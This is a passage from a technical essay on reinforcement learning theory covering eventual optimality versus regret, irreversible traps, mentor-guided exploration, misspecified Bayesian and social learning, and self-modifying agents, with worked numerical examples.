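| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

With n arms, the Bayes-optimal agent at a fixed γ loses εn over the first n steps, while Thompson sampling loses about n/2. Thompson sampling eventually loses less in total because its total loss stops growing. The totals are equal after about n/(2ε) steps, and we can delay that point as long as we like by adding arms or shrinking ε. Thompson sampling's loss per step goes to 0 if the number of steps grows first, and to 1 if the number of arms grows first. The Bayes-optimal agent loses at most ε per step in both cases.

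Thompson sampling doesn't have to start this badly. If the class contains the mixture ξ, as AIXI's usual class does, the agent can give ξ a prior weight of 99%. The data never change that weight, because ξ makes the same predictions as the agent's average over its hypotheses. The agent then follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its draws. The remaining draws still make it optimal in mean, so the same theorem covers agents that behave very differently early on.

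### Guessing a password

Vanessa Kosoy's password game, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), shows that slow learning is sometimes unavoidable. An agent types an n-bit password into a terminal. If the password is right, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it chooses to stay logged in. If the password is wrong, the agent starts again from the beginning, so the game has no traps.

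There are 2ⁿ possible passwords, and a wrong guess rules out only one of them. Finding a 20-bit password takes about 10 million steps on average, and a 40-bit password takes about 22 trillion. But an agent that knows the password needs only n steps to enter it, and describing the game with its password takes only about n bits more than describing the rules alone. The password game therefore rules out a bound on regret for general environments that grows modestly with these two quantities. In bandit problems, by contrast, regret grows only with the square root of the information to be learned. Kosoy regards this as a problem with the usual form of guarantee rather than with the agent, since no agent could search faster.

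For a 20-bit password, an agent that tries every password in turn has an average normalised regret of 0.14 at γ = 0.9, 1.00 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.01 at γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹. At γ = 0.9, regret is low because even an agent that knows the password gets little value from a reward 20 steps away. At γ = 0.9999, the reward is near enough to matter, but the search takes so long that discounting removes almost all of the reward's value.

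Regret goes to 0 if n is fixed and γ goes to 1. It also goes to 0 if γ is fixed and n goes to infinity, because the reward becomes too distant to be worth anything. But if n goes to infinity and γ goes to 1 together, with the time scale 1/(1 − γ) equal to n², regret goes to 1. As in the example of the worker who saved up holidays, the two iterated limits agree but don't show what happens when both parameters change together.

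### What the guarantees imply for a finite life

An agent could take the worst available action for a trillion steps and then start to behave like Inq. It would still be strongly optimal, because what remains of a computable environment after those steps is also computable. A proof of eventual optimality therefore implies nothing about how an agent behaves in any fixed number of early steps. At γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 holds only about 0.004% of the weight in the value measured from the start, so an agent can satisfy the guarantee and still lose nearly all of that value. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this tension between discounting, which prioritizes the present, and a criterion that concerns only the distant future.

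The guarantee rules out some permanent mistakes. If an agent is not strongly optimal, then in some environment of the class it has a positive probability of falling short of the optimal value by a fixed amount infinitely often. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls asymptotic optimality the only criterion for general environments that is nontrivial and objective (it doesn't depend on a prior). But an agent in a trap where all actions are equally bad still counts as optimal.

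To plan for a finite life, one needs either a prior, under which the Bayes-optimal policy for that lifetime is best on average, or a bound on the time that learning takes. Leike and colleagues think such bounds are probably impossible for classes as large as the ones they study. In the password game, for example, an agent can find any password in finite time, but no time limit is long enough for passwords of every length. A narrower class can have such a bound. If the agent knows that the password has 20 bits, it can try every possibility within 21 million steps. That is soon enough for an agent that will live for a billion steps, but one that will live for a million has only a 5% chance of finding the password.

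## Irreversible mistakes: when eventual optimality and low regret disagree

In the password game, a wrong guess wastes only the time the agent took to type it. But some mistakes are permanent, and an agent can ruin itself by making one while searching for the best action.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an example from Hutter. In world 1, choosing action A at the first step leads to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven"), and choosing B leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell"). In world 2, the two actions are swapped. The agent has no information about which world it is in, and nothing it does after the first step affects its rewards.

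From step 2 onwards, every agent's value equals the best attainable from its current state, even in hell, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. But if the agent chooses A with probability p, its normalised regret measured from the start is 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2, so it is at least 1/2 in one of them. This holds for every γ, so no class containing both worlds is learnable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

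The two criteria disagree because they measure from different moments. Regret includes the mistakes that brought the agent to its current position, which eventual optimality leaves out. The shortfall is 0 at every age after the first step, but the regret from the start is at least 1/2 however patient the agent is. Neither number depends on γ, so swapping limits would not settle the disagreement.

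### Mistakes that take longer and longer to undo

The order of limits does matter if the agent can leave hell. Suppose an agent that chooses wrongly gets no reward for D steps and then moves to heaven. The mistake lowers its normalised discounted value by 1 − γᴰ. An agent that tosses a fair coin has a normalised regret of (1 − γᴰ)/2 in both worlds, and every other policy has higher regret in one of them.

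| | D = 10 | D = 1,000 | D = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.048 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| γ = 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| γ = 0.999999 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 | 0.048 |

Regret goes to 0 as γ goes to 1 with D fixed, but it goes to 1/2 as D grows with γ fixed. A true trap corresponds to taking D to infinity first, after which raising γ does not reduce regret. For an agent with a fixed γ, a mistake that takes 1,000 steps to undo may be practically as bad as a permanent one.

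### When eventual optimality implies low regret

Leike and colleagues exclude traps with a condition called recoverability. Let V∗ₜ(π) be the best value attainable from step t, on average, by an agent that has followed policy π until then. If π∗ is the best policy for the environment under the agent's discount, the environment is recoverable when

sup | V∗ₜ(π∗) − V∗ₜ(π) | → 0 as t → ∞,

where the supremum is over all policies π. An agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t, and then switches to the best policy, must be able to do almost as well from then on as one that never made a mistake.

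They prove that in a recoverable environment, an agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, which means that its average loss per step goes to 0. Regret here is undiscounted and compares the agent with the best policy for the first m steps. The discount weights dₖ must be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. The proof has four steps:

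1. Optimality in mean brings the agent's expected value at step t close to the best attainable from where it stands.
2. Recoverability makes that position worth almost as much as the position of any rival policy. So from some step t₀ onwards, no rival's discounted value exceeds the agent's by more than ε. The same t₀ works for all rivals, which is necessary because the best rival may change with m.
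3. Let xₖ be the rival's expected reward at step k minus the agent's. Step 2 limits the discounted averages of xₜ, xₜ₊₁ and so on. Adding up these averages for t from t₀ to m, with suitable multipliers, gives every xₖ up to step m equal weight. The multipliers exist because the discount weights are positive, and are never negative because the weights never increase. With a fixed γ, for example, the first multiplier is 1/(1 − γ) and the rest are 1.
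4. The averages also include rewards after step m, which don't count towards regret. A rival that planned only for the first m steps may do badly later, and this could hide up to about one horizon's worth of the agent's earlier losses.

The result is

Regretₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + Hₘ(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where Hₘ is the effective horizon at age m for a tolerance of ε. Suppose that γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000. Over a million steps, regret is then at most about 20,400, or 2% of the largest possible total reward. As m grows, the first and last terms become negligible compared with m, and ε can be as small as we like. But the theorem does not provide a value for t₀, so it implies no limit on regret over any particular lifetime.

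A small change to the proof extends the theorem to horizons that grow in proportion to the agent's age. Leike and colleagues warn that the theorem can fail for such horizons because the agent might keep exploring for a fixed fraction of its horizon, but that much exploration would already violate optimality in mean. In the changed proof, the rival switches to the best policy after step m, which leaves its first m rewards the same. Recoverability then ensures that the rival's later rewards can offset its lead over the agent in those m steps by at most a small fraction of a horizon.

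The theorem fails when the horizon grows faster. Under the nearly harmonic discount, whose horizon at age k is about k² steps, a bandit agent could pull the worse arm from step T to step T ln T, for a sparse sequence of ever larger T. These stretches take up a vanishing share of the discount weight, so the agent is still optimal in mean. But by the end of each stretch, it has pulled the worse arm on most of its steps.

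### A horizon that grows, but not too fast

A fixed γ makes recoverability very demanding. Suppose an agent starts in a room that pays 0.92 per step. Another room pays 1, but moving there takes ten steps without reward. At γ = 0.99, moving gives a discounted average reward of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the best policy under this discount is to stay. Compared with an agent that moves immediately, the one that stays loses about 0.08 per step, so its regret grows in proportion to its lifetime and reaches about 80,000 over a million steps.

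The agent can leave the first room at any time, yet the environment is not recoverable, because the gap in value between the two rooms is 0.08 at every age and recoverability requires it to shrink to 0. With a fixed horizon, the gap would shrink to 0 only if the environment made recovery easier over time.

As the horizon grows, ten steps become a smaller fraction of it, so the gap shrinks even though the environment stays the same. Leike and colleagues note that with a growing horizon, every finite, weakly communicating process is recoverable, even if the agent sees its state only partially. A process is weakly communicating if, from any state, some policy eventually reaches any other.

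A discount with a suitable horizon is

dₜ = e^(−√t)/√t.

The weights from step t onwards add up to about 2e^(−√t), so the horizon that leaves out a fraction ε of that weight is about 2√t ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)². For ε = 5%, the horizon is about 610 steps at age 10,000 and 6,000 steps at age 1,000,000. It grows tenfold but falls from 6% of the agent's age to 0.6%. In the two-room example, an agent with this discount moves at about step 3,700, and its regret stays near 300 however long it lives.

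Eventual optimality and low regret agree here because the agent's age and horizon go to infinity together at a controlled rate. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any discount, so under this discount it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class.

A growing horizon can also help a Bayes-optimal agent. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter proved that such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its class contains only finite Markov decision processes without traps and its horizon grows without bound. Exploring such a process from scratch takes a roughly fixed number of steps, which eventually becomes a negligible fraction of the horizon. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still prevent the agent from exploring.

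The converse of the regret theorem is false. The agent from the previous section that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not optimal in mean, but its regret grows only logarithmically.

### An agent that tries everything

The recoverability assumption rules out traps. If an environment contains traps, an agent guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is likely to fall into one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who designed Inq, prove this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

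They call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation in which a particular plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise, they say the event becomes inaccessible. They prove that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the environment satisfies "No Heaven", the assumption that the agent's value does not approach its maximum of 1, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent can still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often under this assumption, as long as such rewards don't eventually take up nearly all of its effective horizon.

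The proof uses the same device as the argument against deterministic policies in the previous section. Suppose the agent tries a plan exactly n times, although it keeps having the opportunity to try it again. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the plan has been carried out n + 1 times, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never discovers the difference, and by the No Heaven assumption its value is below 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often. Trying the plan once more would give a value of 1, so the agent is not strongly optimal in that environment. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

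If each attempt at some plan destroys the agent with probability at least 0.001, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is below 0.005%. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. That would not handicap a chess program, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to be incapacitated for that to happen.

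Without the No Heaven assumption, an agent could safely stop exploring once it recognised that it would receive near-maximal rewards forever. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq would keep exploring even then, so the result applies to them without the assumption. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, covering events that remain possible in a positive fraction of all steps.

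The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Inq follows any given ten-step expedition so rarely that an accident requiring ten unusual actions in a row could be extremely far off, whereas a single step off a cliff could come early. Destruction may leave the agent with no reward ever again. In that case, its regret from the start grows in proportion to its lifetime, but its shortfall is 0 because no policy could do better from there. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps fall into traps when there are any. The theorem shows that this also happens to agents that meet the much weaker requirement of eventual optimality.

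### Asking a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's policies. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When it chooses for itself, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

If the horizon is bounded and both priors include the truth, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to 0, and Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The mentor need not be close to optimal, and Mentee can surpass it.

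Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

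Mentee may wrongly infer that a dangerous action is good and take it without asking the mentor. If the action led into a trap, Mentee's guarantee would still hold, because the mentor could do no better from there.

Plaut and colleagues instead measure regret from the start, comparing the agent's total reward over T steps with what the mentor would have earned from the same initial state. An agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven therefore accumulates regret at every later step. In the two-world example, the agent can follow the mentor to heaven by asking one question at step 1.

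Plaut and colleagues' agent can meet infinitely many states, but it assumes that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in similar states. If states are points in n dimensions, the agent asks for help when the current state is farther than T^(−1/(n+1)) from every state in which the mentor advised the action it now intends to take. It also occasionally asks at random, to improve its predictions of the mentor's choices. If the threshold stayed fixed as T grew, small risks could add up over a long life. If it were 0, the agent would ask about every new state. The threshold shrinks at a rate that makes both regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to 0.

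The improvement can be very slow. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, Plaut and colleagues' bound on regret per step is T^(−1/(2n+2)). After a million steps, the bound is about 0.03 for n = 1 but 0.53 for n = 10. The agent also needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

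An earlier algorithm by Vanessa Kosoy has normalised regret that goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, where regret is measured against the best policy rather than the mentor's. This result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, and a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

### Settling for the best bet

Without a mentor, the agent may have to give up the goal of doing well in every possible world. Kosoy regards Bayes-optimality as the natural standard when a class contains traps. An agent that gives world 1 a probability of 0.7 should choose A, for an expected reward of 0.7 per step. Its regret is 1 if it turns out to be in world 2, but it had no way to find out which world it was in before choosing.

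This standard also allows the agent to stop exploring, as the bandit agent did when it dropped a good arm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider stopping reasonable because endless exploration leads to destruction or incapacity.

However, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that if traps are possible, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even with just a few deterministic hypotheses and a small number of states. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. But in a small Markov decision process without traps, algorithms can approach Bayes-optimality in polynomial time.

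One can therefore assume that there are no traps, as much of reinforcement learning theory does. Kosoy objects that the real world contains cliffs, and that dealing with other agents is often irreversible because they remember what happened. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world with them.

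Kosoy also suggests a compromise in which the agent starts with some actions that it knows to be safe. By exploring these, it may learn that other actions are safe, and it can then explore those. The benchmark would be the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way. In the two-world example, neither action is known to be safe, so this agent could not begin. With a rich prior, it could establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

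## Nearly correct models under long horizons and unlimited data

Suppose an agent believes that a certain state pays a reward of 1 at every step forever. In truth, the state breaks down with probability ε after each step, and it never pays again after a breakdown. The reward t steps from now therefore arrives with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the state's normalised discounted value is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ(1 − ε) + γ²(1 − ε)² + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

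The agent expects a value of 1. If ε goes to 0 first, the true value also tends to 1 and stays there as γ goes to 1. If γ goes to 1 first, the true value tends to 0 for every positive ε. If they change together, with ε = c(1 − γ), the true value tends to 1/(1 + c), which can be any number between 0 and 1 depending on c. With ε = 0.001, the true value is 0.91 at γ = 0.99, 0.50 at γ = 0.999 and 0.09 at γ = 0.9999.

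The formula is the fraction m/(m + n) from the example of learning and practising a trade. Here m is 1/ε, the expected number of payments, and n is γ/(1 − γ), which is close to the agent's time scale. The same model is therefore nearly correct for an agent that looks 100 steps ahead and badly wrong for one that looks 10,000 steps ahead.

The error can also change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent must choose once between this state and a safe one that gives a reward of 0.5 forever. It chooses this state whatever γ is. That is the right choice at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.9999 the agent gets 0.41 less than the safe state would have given it.

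### Model error as extra discounting

The standard bound on such errors is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the value of one policy in two Markov decision processes. Suppose their rewards differ by at most ε_R per step, and the probabilities they give to any set of next states differ by at most ε. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the normalised values then differ by at most

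ε_R + γε/(1 − γ).

The first term does not depend on γ, so small errors about rewards stay small however patient the agent is. The second term grows with patience. With ε = 0.001, it is 0.099 at γ = 0.99 and about 10 at γ = 0.9999, although normalised values cannot differ by more than 1.

The bound becomes useless because the usual proof adds a fresh error of ε at every step. After 1,000 steps it has counted a total error of 1, and it keeps adding. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two processes still have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of this overlap, so after 1,000 steps at least 37% remains. If the rewards are correct, their bound on the difference in value is

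1 − (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

This bound equals the error in the opening example, so no smaller bound can hold in general. Both are 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.91 at γ = 0.9999.

Lobel and Parr interpret the error as extra discounting. The breakdowns have the same effect on the sum of rewards as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε). At γ = 0.9999 and ε = 0.001, this shortens the time scale from 10,000 steps to about 909.

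An agent that follows the best policy for the wrong model loses at most twice the bound, so the loss goes to 0 as γ goes to 1 if ε shrinks faster than 1 − γ. Data can reduce ε if the agent's hypotheses allow for breakdowns, but a patient agent needs a lot of data. For example, an agent might watch such states for 10,000 steps without seeing a breakdown. This would happen about 5% of the time if the breakdown rate were 0.0003, and at that rate the state is worth only 0.25 to an agent with γ = 0.9999.

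### A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all wrong

If every hypothesis contains the same error, more data will not remove it. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian with a misspecified model settles on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Relative entropy, the measure of prediction error in Gossner's proof about reputations, also measures how fast evidence builds up against a hypothesis.

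Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and an agent considers only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.8, which it initially finds equally likely. Both are off by 0.2, but their relative entropies are

0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081 and 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent gives odds of about 17 billion to 1 in favour of a 0.4 probability of heads. The agent is almost certain that the coin favours tails, although most tosses have come up heads.

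A slower learner can do better here. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study agents that move only part of the way from their old belief to the Bayesian one, and take smaller steps as data accumulate. They prove that such an agent's predictions approach those of the best mixture of its hypotheses. In the coin example, the agent eventually gives each hypothesis a weight of one half, and correctly assigns heads a probability of 0.6.

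The agent's own actions can also determine which data it sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, prove that beliefs then concentrate on the hypotheses with the lowest average relative entropy, weighting each action by how often the agent has taken it. Consider a seller who can charge 1 or 2 and wants to earn as much as possible from the next customer. The seller has two hypotheses about customers, each right about only one of the prices.

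| | Share who buy at price 1 | Share who buy at price 2 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis "poor" | 50% | 20% | 1 |
| Hypothesis "rich" | 80% | 60% | 2 |
| Truth | 80% | 20% | 1 |

When the seller charges 2, sales fit the first hypothesis, so the seller eventually lowers the price to 1. Sales then fit the second hypothesis, and the seller eventually raises the price back to 2. The price never settles, but the share of time the seller charges 2 converges to about 37%, where the two hypotheses fit the data equally well. The seller earns 0.65 per customer on average, compared with 0.8 from always charging 1. Esponda and colleagues use a generalised differential equation to describe how these shares evolve, and give other examples in which even the shares never converge.

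These agents' models are far from correct. If no hypothesis comes close to the truth, an agent needs a different kind of guarantee, such as the kind researchers seek in infra-Bayesianism. Whether a nearly correct model does little harm depends on where the data come from.

### Learning from people who learn from each other

*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies a large population trying to learn a fixed fact, such as the quality of a product. Each person receives one private signal at the start. In every later round, everyone chooses one of two actions, such as recommending the product or not, and sees the choice of one randomly chosen person. Choices depend on tastes as well as beliefs, so people need to know how tastes vary to interpret the choices they see. If everyone knows the distribution of tastes, almost everyone learns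 the truth in the long run.

Now suppose that 11% of reviewers are fake and always recommend the product, but everyone thinks the figure is 10%. Quality is a number between 0 and 1, and if genuine reviewers believe it is x, a share x of them recommend the product. The true quality is 0.2, and people initially believe this because of their private signals. The share of recommendations is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.2 = 0.288, but people expected 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.28. They conclude that the quality is about 0.209. More genuine reviewers then recommend the product, so the next share is also higher than expected, and people raise their estimate again.

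If everyone could see the overall share in each round, the gap between their belief and 1 would be multiplied by 0.89/0.90 each round. After 100 rounds they would believe that the quality was 0.74, and after 400 rounds, 0.99. If the true share of fake reviewers were 10.1%, their belief would take about ten times as long to rise but would still approach 1. The belief tends to 0.2 as the error goes to 0 for any fixed number of rounds, but to 1 as the number of rounds grows for any fixed positive error.

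Frick and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution of tastes and any state, some arbitrarily small misperception makes almost everyone certain of that state in the long run, whatever the true state is.

In the proof, a shared belief that the quality is x can last only if the share of recommendations people expect equals the share that occurs. Otherwise, some other quality would explain the data better. The expected share depends on x and the perceived distribution of tastes, and the actual share depends on x and the true distribution. Neither depends on the true quality. Frick and colleagues call this "decoupled" learning. If people know the distribution, the shares match at every x, and the private signals determine where beliefs settle. If people are slightly wrong about it, the shares may match at only one x. With a misperception chosen so that the two distributions cross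 once, in the right direction, beliefs move towards that x from both sides. The rest of the proof shows that random meetings lead to the same resting points.

If people instead underestimate how much tastes vary, they may all settle on the same intermediate quality. For any misperception of a sufficiently smooth distribution, long-run beliefs can take only finitely many values, although the true quality can take infinitely many.

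But the collapse can be extremely slow. In the full model, people eventually give all their past meetings about equal weight. The approximation used in the proof then implies that the gap in the fake-review example shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−1/90) after t rounds. Halving the gap takes about 2⁹⁰ (roughly 10²⁷) times as many rounds. So although an error of one percentage point would ruin learning in the limit, it would hardly affect anyone's beliefs in a human lifetime.

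### Misreading a missing choice

A small error about whom people observe can also prevent them from learning the truth. In Zhao (2026), *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, people take turns guessing whether the state is 0 or 1. Each has a private signal and sees some of the earlier guesses. In one example, a platform shows each guess of 1 with probability 1 − δ and never shows a guess of 0, but people think it shows every guess of 1, so they read every missing guess as a 0.

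If people knew the platform's rule, they would eventually learn the state, provided that private signals can be arbitrarily strong in both directions. Because they believe the wrong rule, they keep making mistakes. If the state is 1, the previous person's guess is missing with probability at least δ. When it is missing, the next person infers that it was 0, and so considers state 1 no more likely than state 0. Any private signal that favours 0 then leads to a wrong guess.

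If 30% of private signals in state 1 favour 0, an error of δ = 0.01 makes at least 0.3% of guesses wrong at every date. This lower bound goes to 0 with δ, though the actual share of wrong guesses may be higher. Zhao thus proves that learning stays imperfect, while Frick and colleagues prove that everyone can become certain of a falsehood.

### What keeps small errors small

A lone observer of the fake reviews would do much better than the population. If the genuine reviewers know the true quality, the share of recommendations stays at 0.288, and the observer concludes that the quality is 0.209 and never moves further from the truth. Frick and colleagues prove that a lone learner's long-run error shrinks to zero as its misperception does, provided that the share it observes always rises, or always falls, with the state. Under mild conditions, the same is true if the learner's actions affect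 the data.

Direct evidence can protect a population too. Suppose some genuine reviewers test the product and recommend it according to its true quality of 0.2, while the others keep learning from recommendations. The table shows what the others eventually believe the quality to be. They believe that 10% of reviewers are fake, and the columns show how far this is below the true share.

| Share of genuine reviewers who test | 1 percentage point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
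|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People learn the truth if the error goes to 0 while the share of testers stays fixed, but they end up believing that the quality is 1 if the share of testers goes to 0 first. The outcome depends on the size of the error relative to the amount of direct evidence. Frick and colleagues find the same pattern when everyone keeps receiving private signals. Small errors then have small effects, but when the signals are weaker, the errors must be smaller for this to hold.

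Coarse categories also help. If the quality can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a share of 0.288 is closer to the 0.28 that people expect at quality 0.2 than to the 0.37 they expect at 0.3, so they don't change their minds. With steps of 0.01, their estimate drifts up to about 0.55. For any finite set of states, sufficiently small errors do no harm, but the largest harmless error shrinks to 0 as the set becomes finer. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank may therefore have reason to make vague announcements.

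A minority that knows the true distribution of tastes can guide everyone else, but only if it also knows exactly how many people are mistaken. If the minority is even slightly wrong about this number, an arbitrarily small misperception among the others can again make everyone certain of the same wrong state.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

The guarantee for a lone learner requires different states to produce different data. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows what can happen without this condition. A worker tries to explain a disappointing career by ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. In one version of the example, the worker receives three kinds of feedback and believes that their averages are

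q(c − d)³, q(q − c)³ and −q²(q − c)²,

where d is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The true averages are 0, 0 and τ. If τ = 0, the worker's model is correct. If τ is positive, it is misspecified, because the model allows only zero or negative averages for the third kind.

For every τ ≥ 0, the same two explanations tie for the best fit. Either the worker has no ability (q = 0), or circumstances exactly cancel out the worker's ability (q = c = d). Bayes' rule selects the explanation with more close alternatives that fit almost as well, though Berk's theorem does not determine which one it will be.

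After t observations, the alternatives still plausible are those with relative entropy within about 1/t of the minimum. Around q = 0 they form a strip with a width of about t^(−1/2). Around q = c = d, if τ = 0, c can differ from d by about t^(−1/6) and q from c by about t^(−1/4), so the plausible area is about t^(−5/12). This area shrinks more slowly than the strip, so the worker eventually blames circumstances. If τ is positive, however small, a difference between q and c worsens the fit much faster. The area then shrinks like t^(−2/3), faster than the strip, and the worker eventually blames a lack of ability.

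The order of limits matters here too. If τ goes to 0 while t stays fixed, the worker's beliefs approach those under the correct model. If t goes to infinity first, the worker ends up blaming ability, however small the positive value of τ. Beliefs change slowly. When τ = 0, the odds in favour of circumstances grow like t^(1/12), so, ignoring constant factors, a million observations raise them only by a factor of about 3. When τ = 0.001, ability becomes the favoured explanation only after about τ⁻³, or a billion, observations.

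Jin points out that the data here always depend on the truth, unlike in Frick and colleagues' model. The worker also continues to predict the feedback as accurately as the model allows. But the two explanations differ on whether the worker should look for another job, since better circumstances would not help a worker with no ability.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Small imperfections may also grow if an agent can change its own policy. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) starts from a result by Everitt and colleagues that this ability does not harm a perfectly rational agent. At every step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. The paper then considers four imperfections: the agent may optimise imperfectly, have slightly wrong values, have slightly wrong beliefs, or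 discount the future too much.

An agent's optimisation can get worse with time only if it is imperfect. Suppose the agent's choices at the start are worth at most ε less than the best ones. A loss of L measured from step t reduces the value at the start by only γᵗL. The agent may therefore accept a future policy that loses up to ε/γᵗ from step t on, and this bound grows exponentially with t until it reaches the largest possible loss.

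At γ = 0.99, all the rewards after step 688 are together worth less than 0.001 at the start, so an agent that tolerates a normalised loss of 0.001 might turn itself into one that earns nothing after that step. At γ = 0.9999, this could happen after about 69,000 steps. For any fixed t, the possible loss falls back to ε as γ goes to 1, but it becomes total as t grows with γ fixed.

Tětek and colleagues show that such losses are possible, not that they are likely. Someone who cares only about value discounted from the start loses at most ε. The decline matters if the designers care about later rewards and discounted them only to make planning easier. An agent does not decline this way if it cannot modify itself and its policy is within ε of the best in every situation.

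With the other three imperfections, an agent that optimises perfectly has no reason to adopt a policy that looks worse by its nearly correct standards. The bounds on its losses are therefore the same at every age, but they may be large. If the agent misjudges each reward by at most ε, its normalised loss is at most 2ε for every γ. If its beliefs about the next observation are off by at most ε, the bound is twice the error in the opening calculation. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.18 at γ = 0.99, but it is above 1, and therefore uninformative, at γ = 0.9999.

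## Environments outside the agent's hypothesis class

A real agent's hypothesis class will rarely contain its true environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that an agent with limited computing power can usually learn only hypotheses that take little computation to simulate, while the world contains other agents as complex as itself. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives several examples of agents that learn every environment in a broad class but do poorly outside it.

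Suppose action X always gives a reward of 1 and action Y always gives 0. At every step the agent also observes a 0 or a 1. One policy plays Y as long as the observations read 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Once the pattern breaks, it plays X forever. In a bandit, the probability of observing a 1 depends only on the current action, so the pattern eventually breaks, and the policy plays Y at most 2.2 times on average. Its normalised regret is therefore at most 2.2 × (1 − γ), or 0.022 at γ = 0.99. This bound goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the policy learns every bandit. But if the observations follow the pattern forever, the policy always plays Y, and its normalised regret is 1 for every γ.

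This policy is ruled out if the agent must learn a larger class, such as the processes with k hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Two states are enough to produce the alternating pattern, so an agent that learns all two-state processes must do well on it. But a process with k states can repeat a pattern forever only if the pattern's period is at most k, so a policy can play Y on a pattern with a longer period q and still learn the class. As γ goes to 1, the largest regret that the guarantee allows on a pattern with period q therefore goes to 0 if k is at least q, and to 1 otherwise. The limit is then 0 if k goes to infinity before q, and 1 if q goes first.

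The class of all finite-state processes covers every repeating pattern, but a policy can still fail on a sequence that never repeats. The post uses a sequence based on the square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square above 1. The observation is 1 at square-free steps and 0 at all others, so the first ten observations are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Under any finite-state process, the observations are very unlikely to follow this sequence for long, so a policy can play Y on it and still learn the class. But a short program can generate the sequence, so a real environment might well produce it.

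The post's author finds such policies contrived. A Bayes-optimal agent would avoid them if some hypothesis gave every finite sequence a positive probability and the agent were certain that its actions don't affect the observations. Replacing Y with X would then always raise its expected reward.

### False promises

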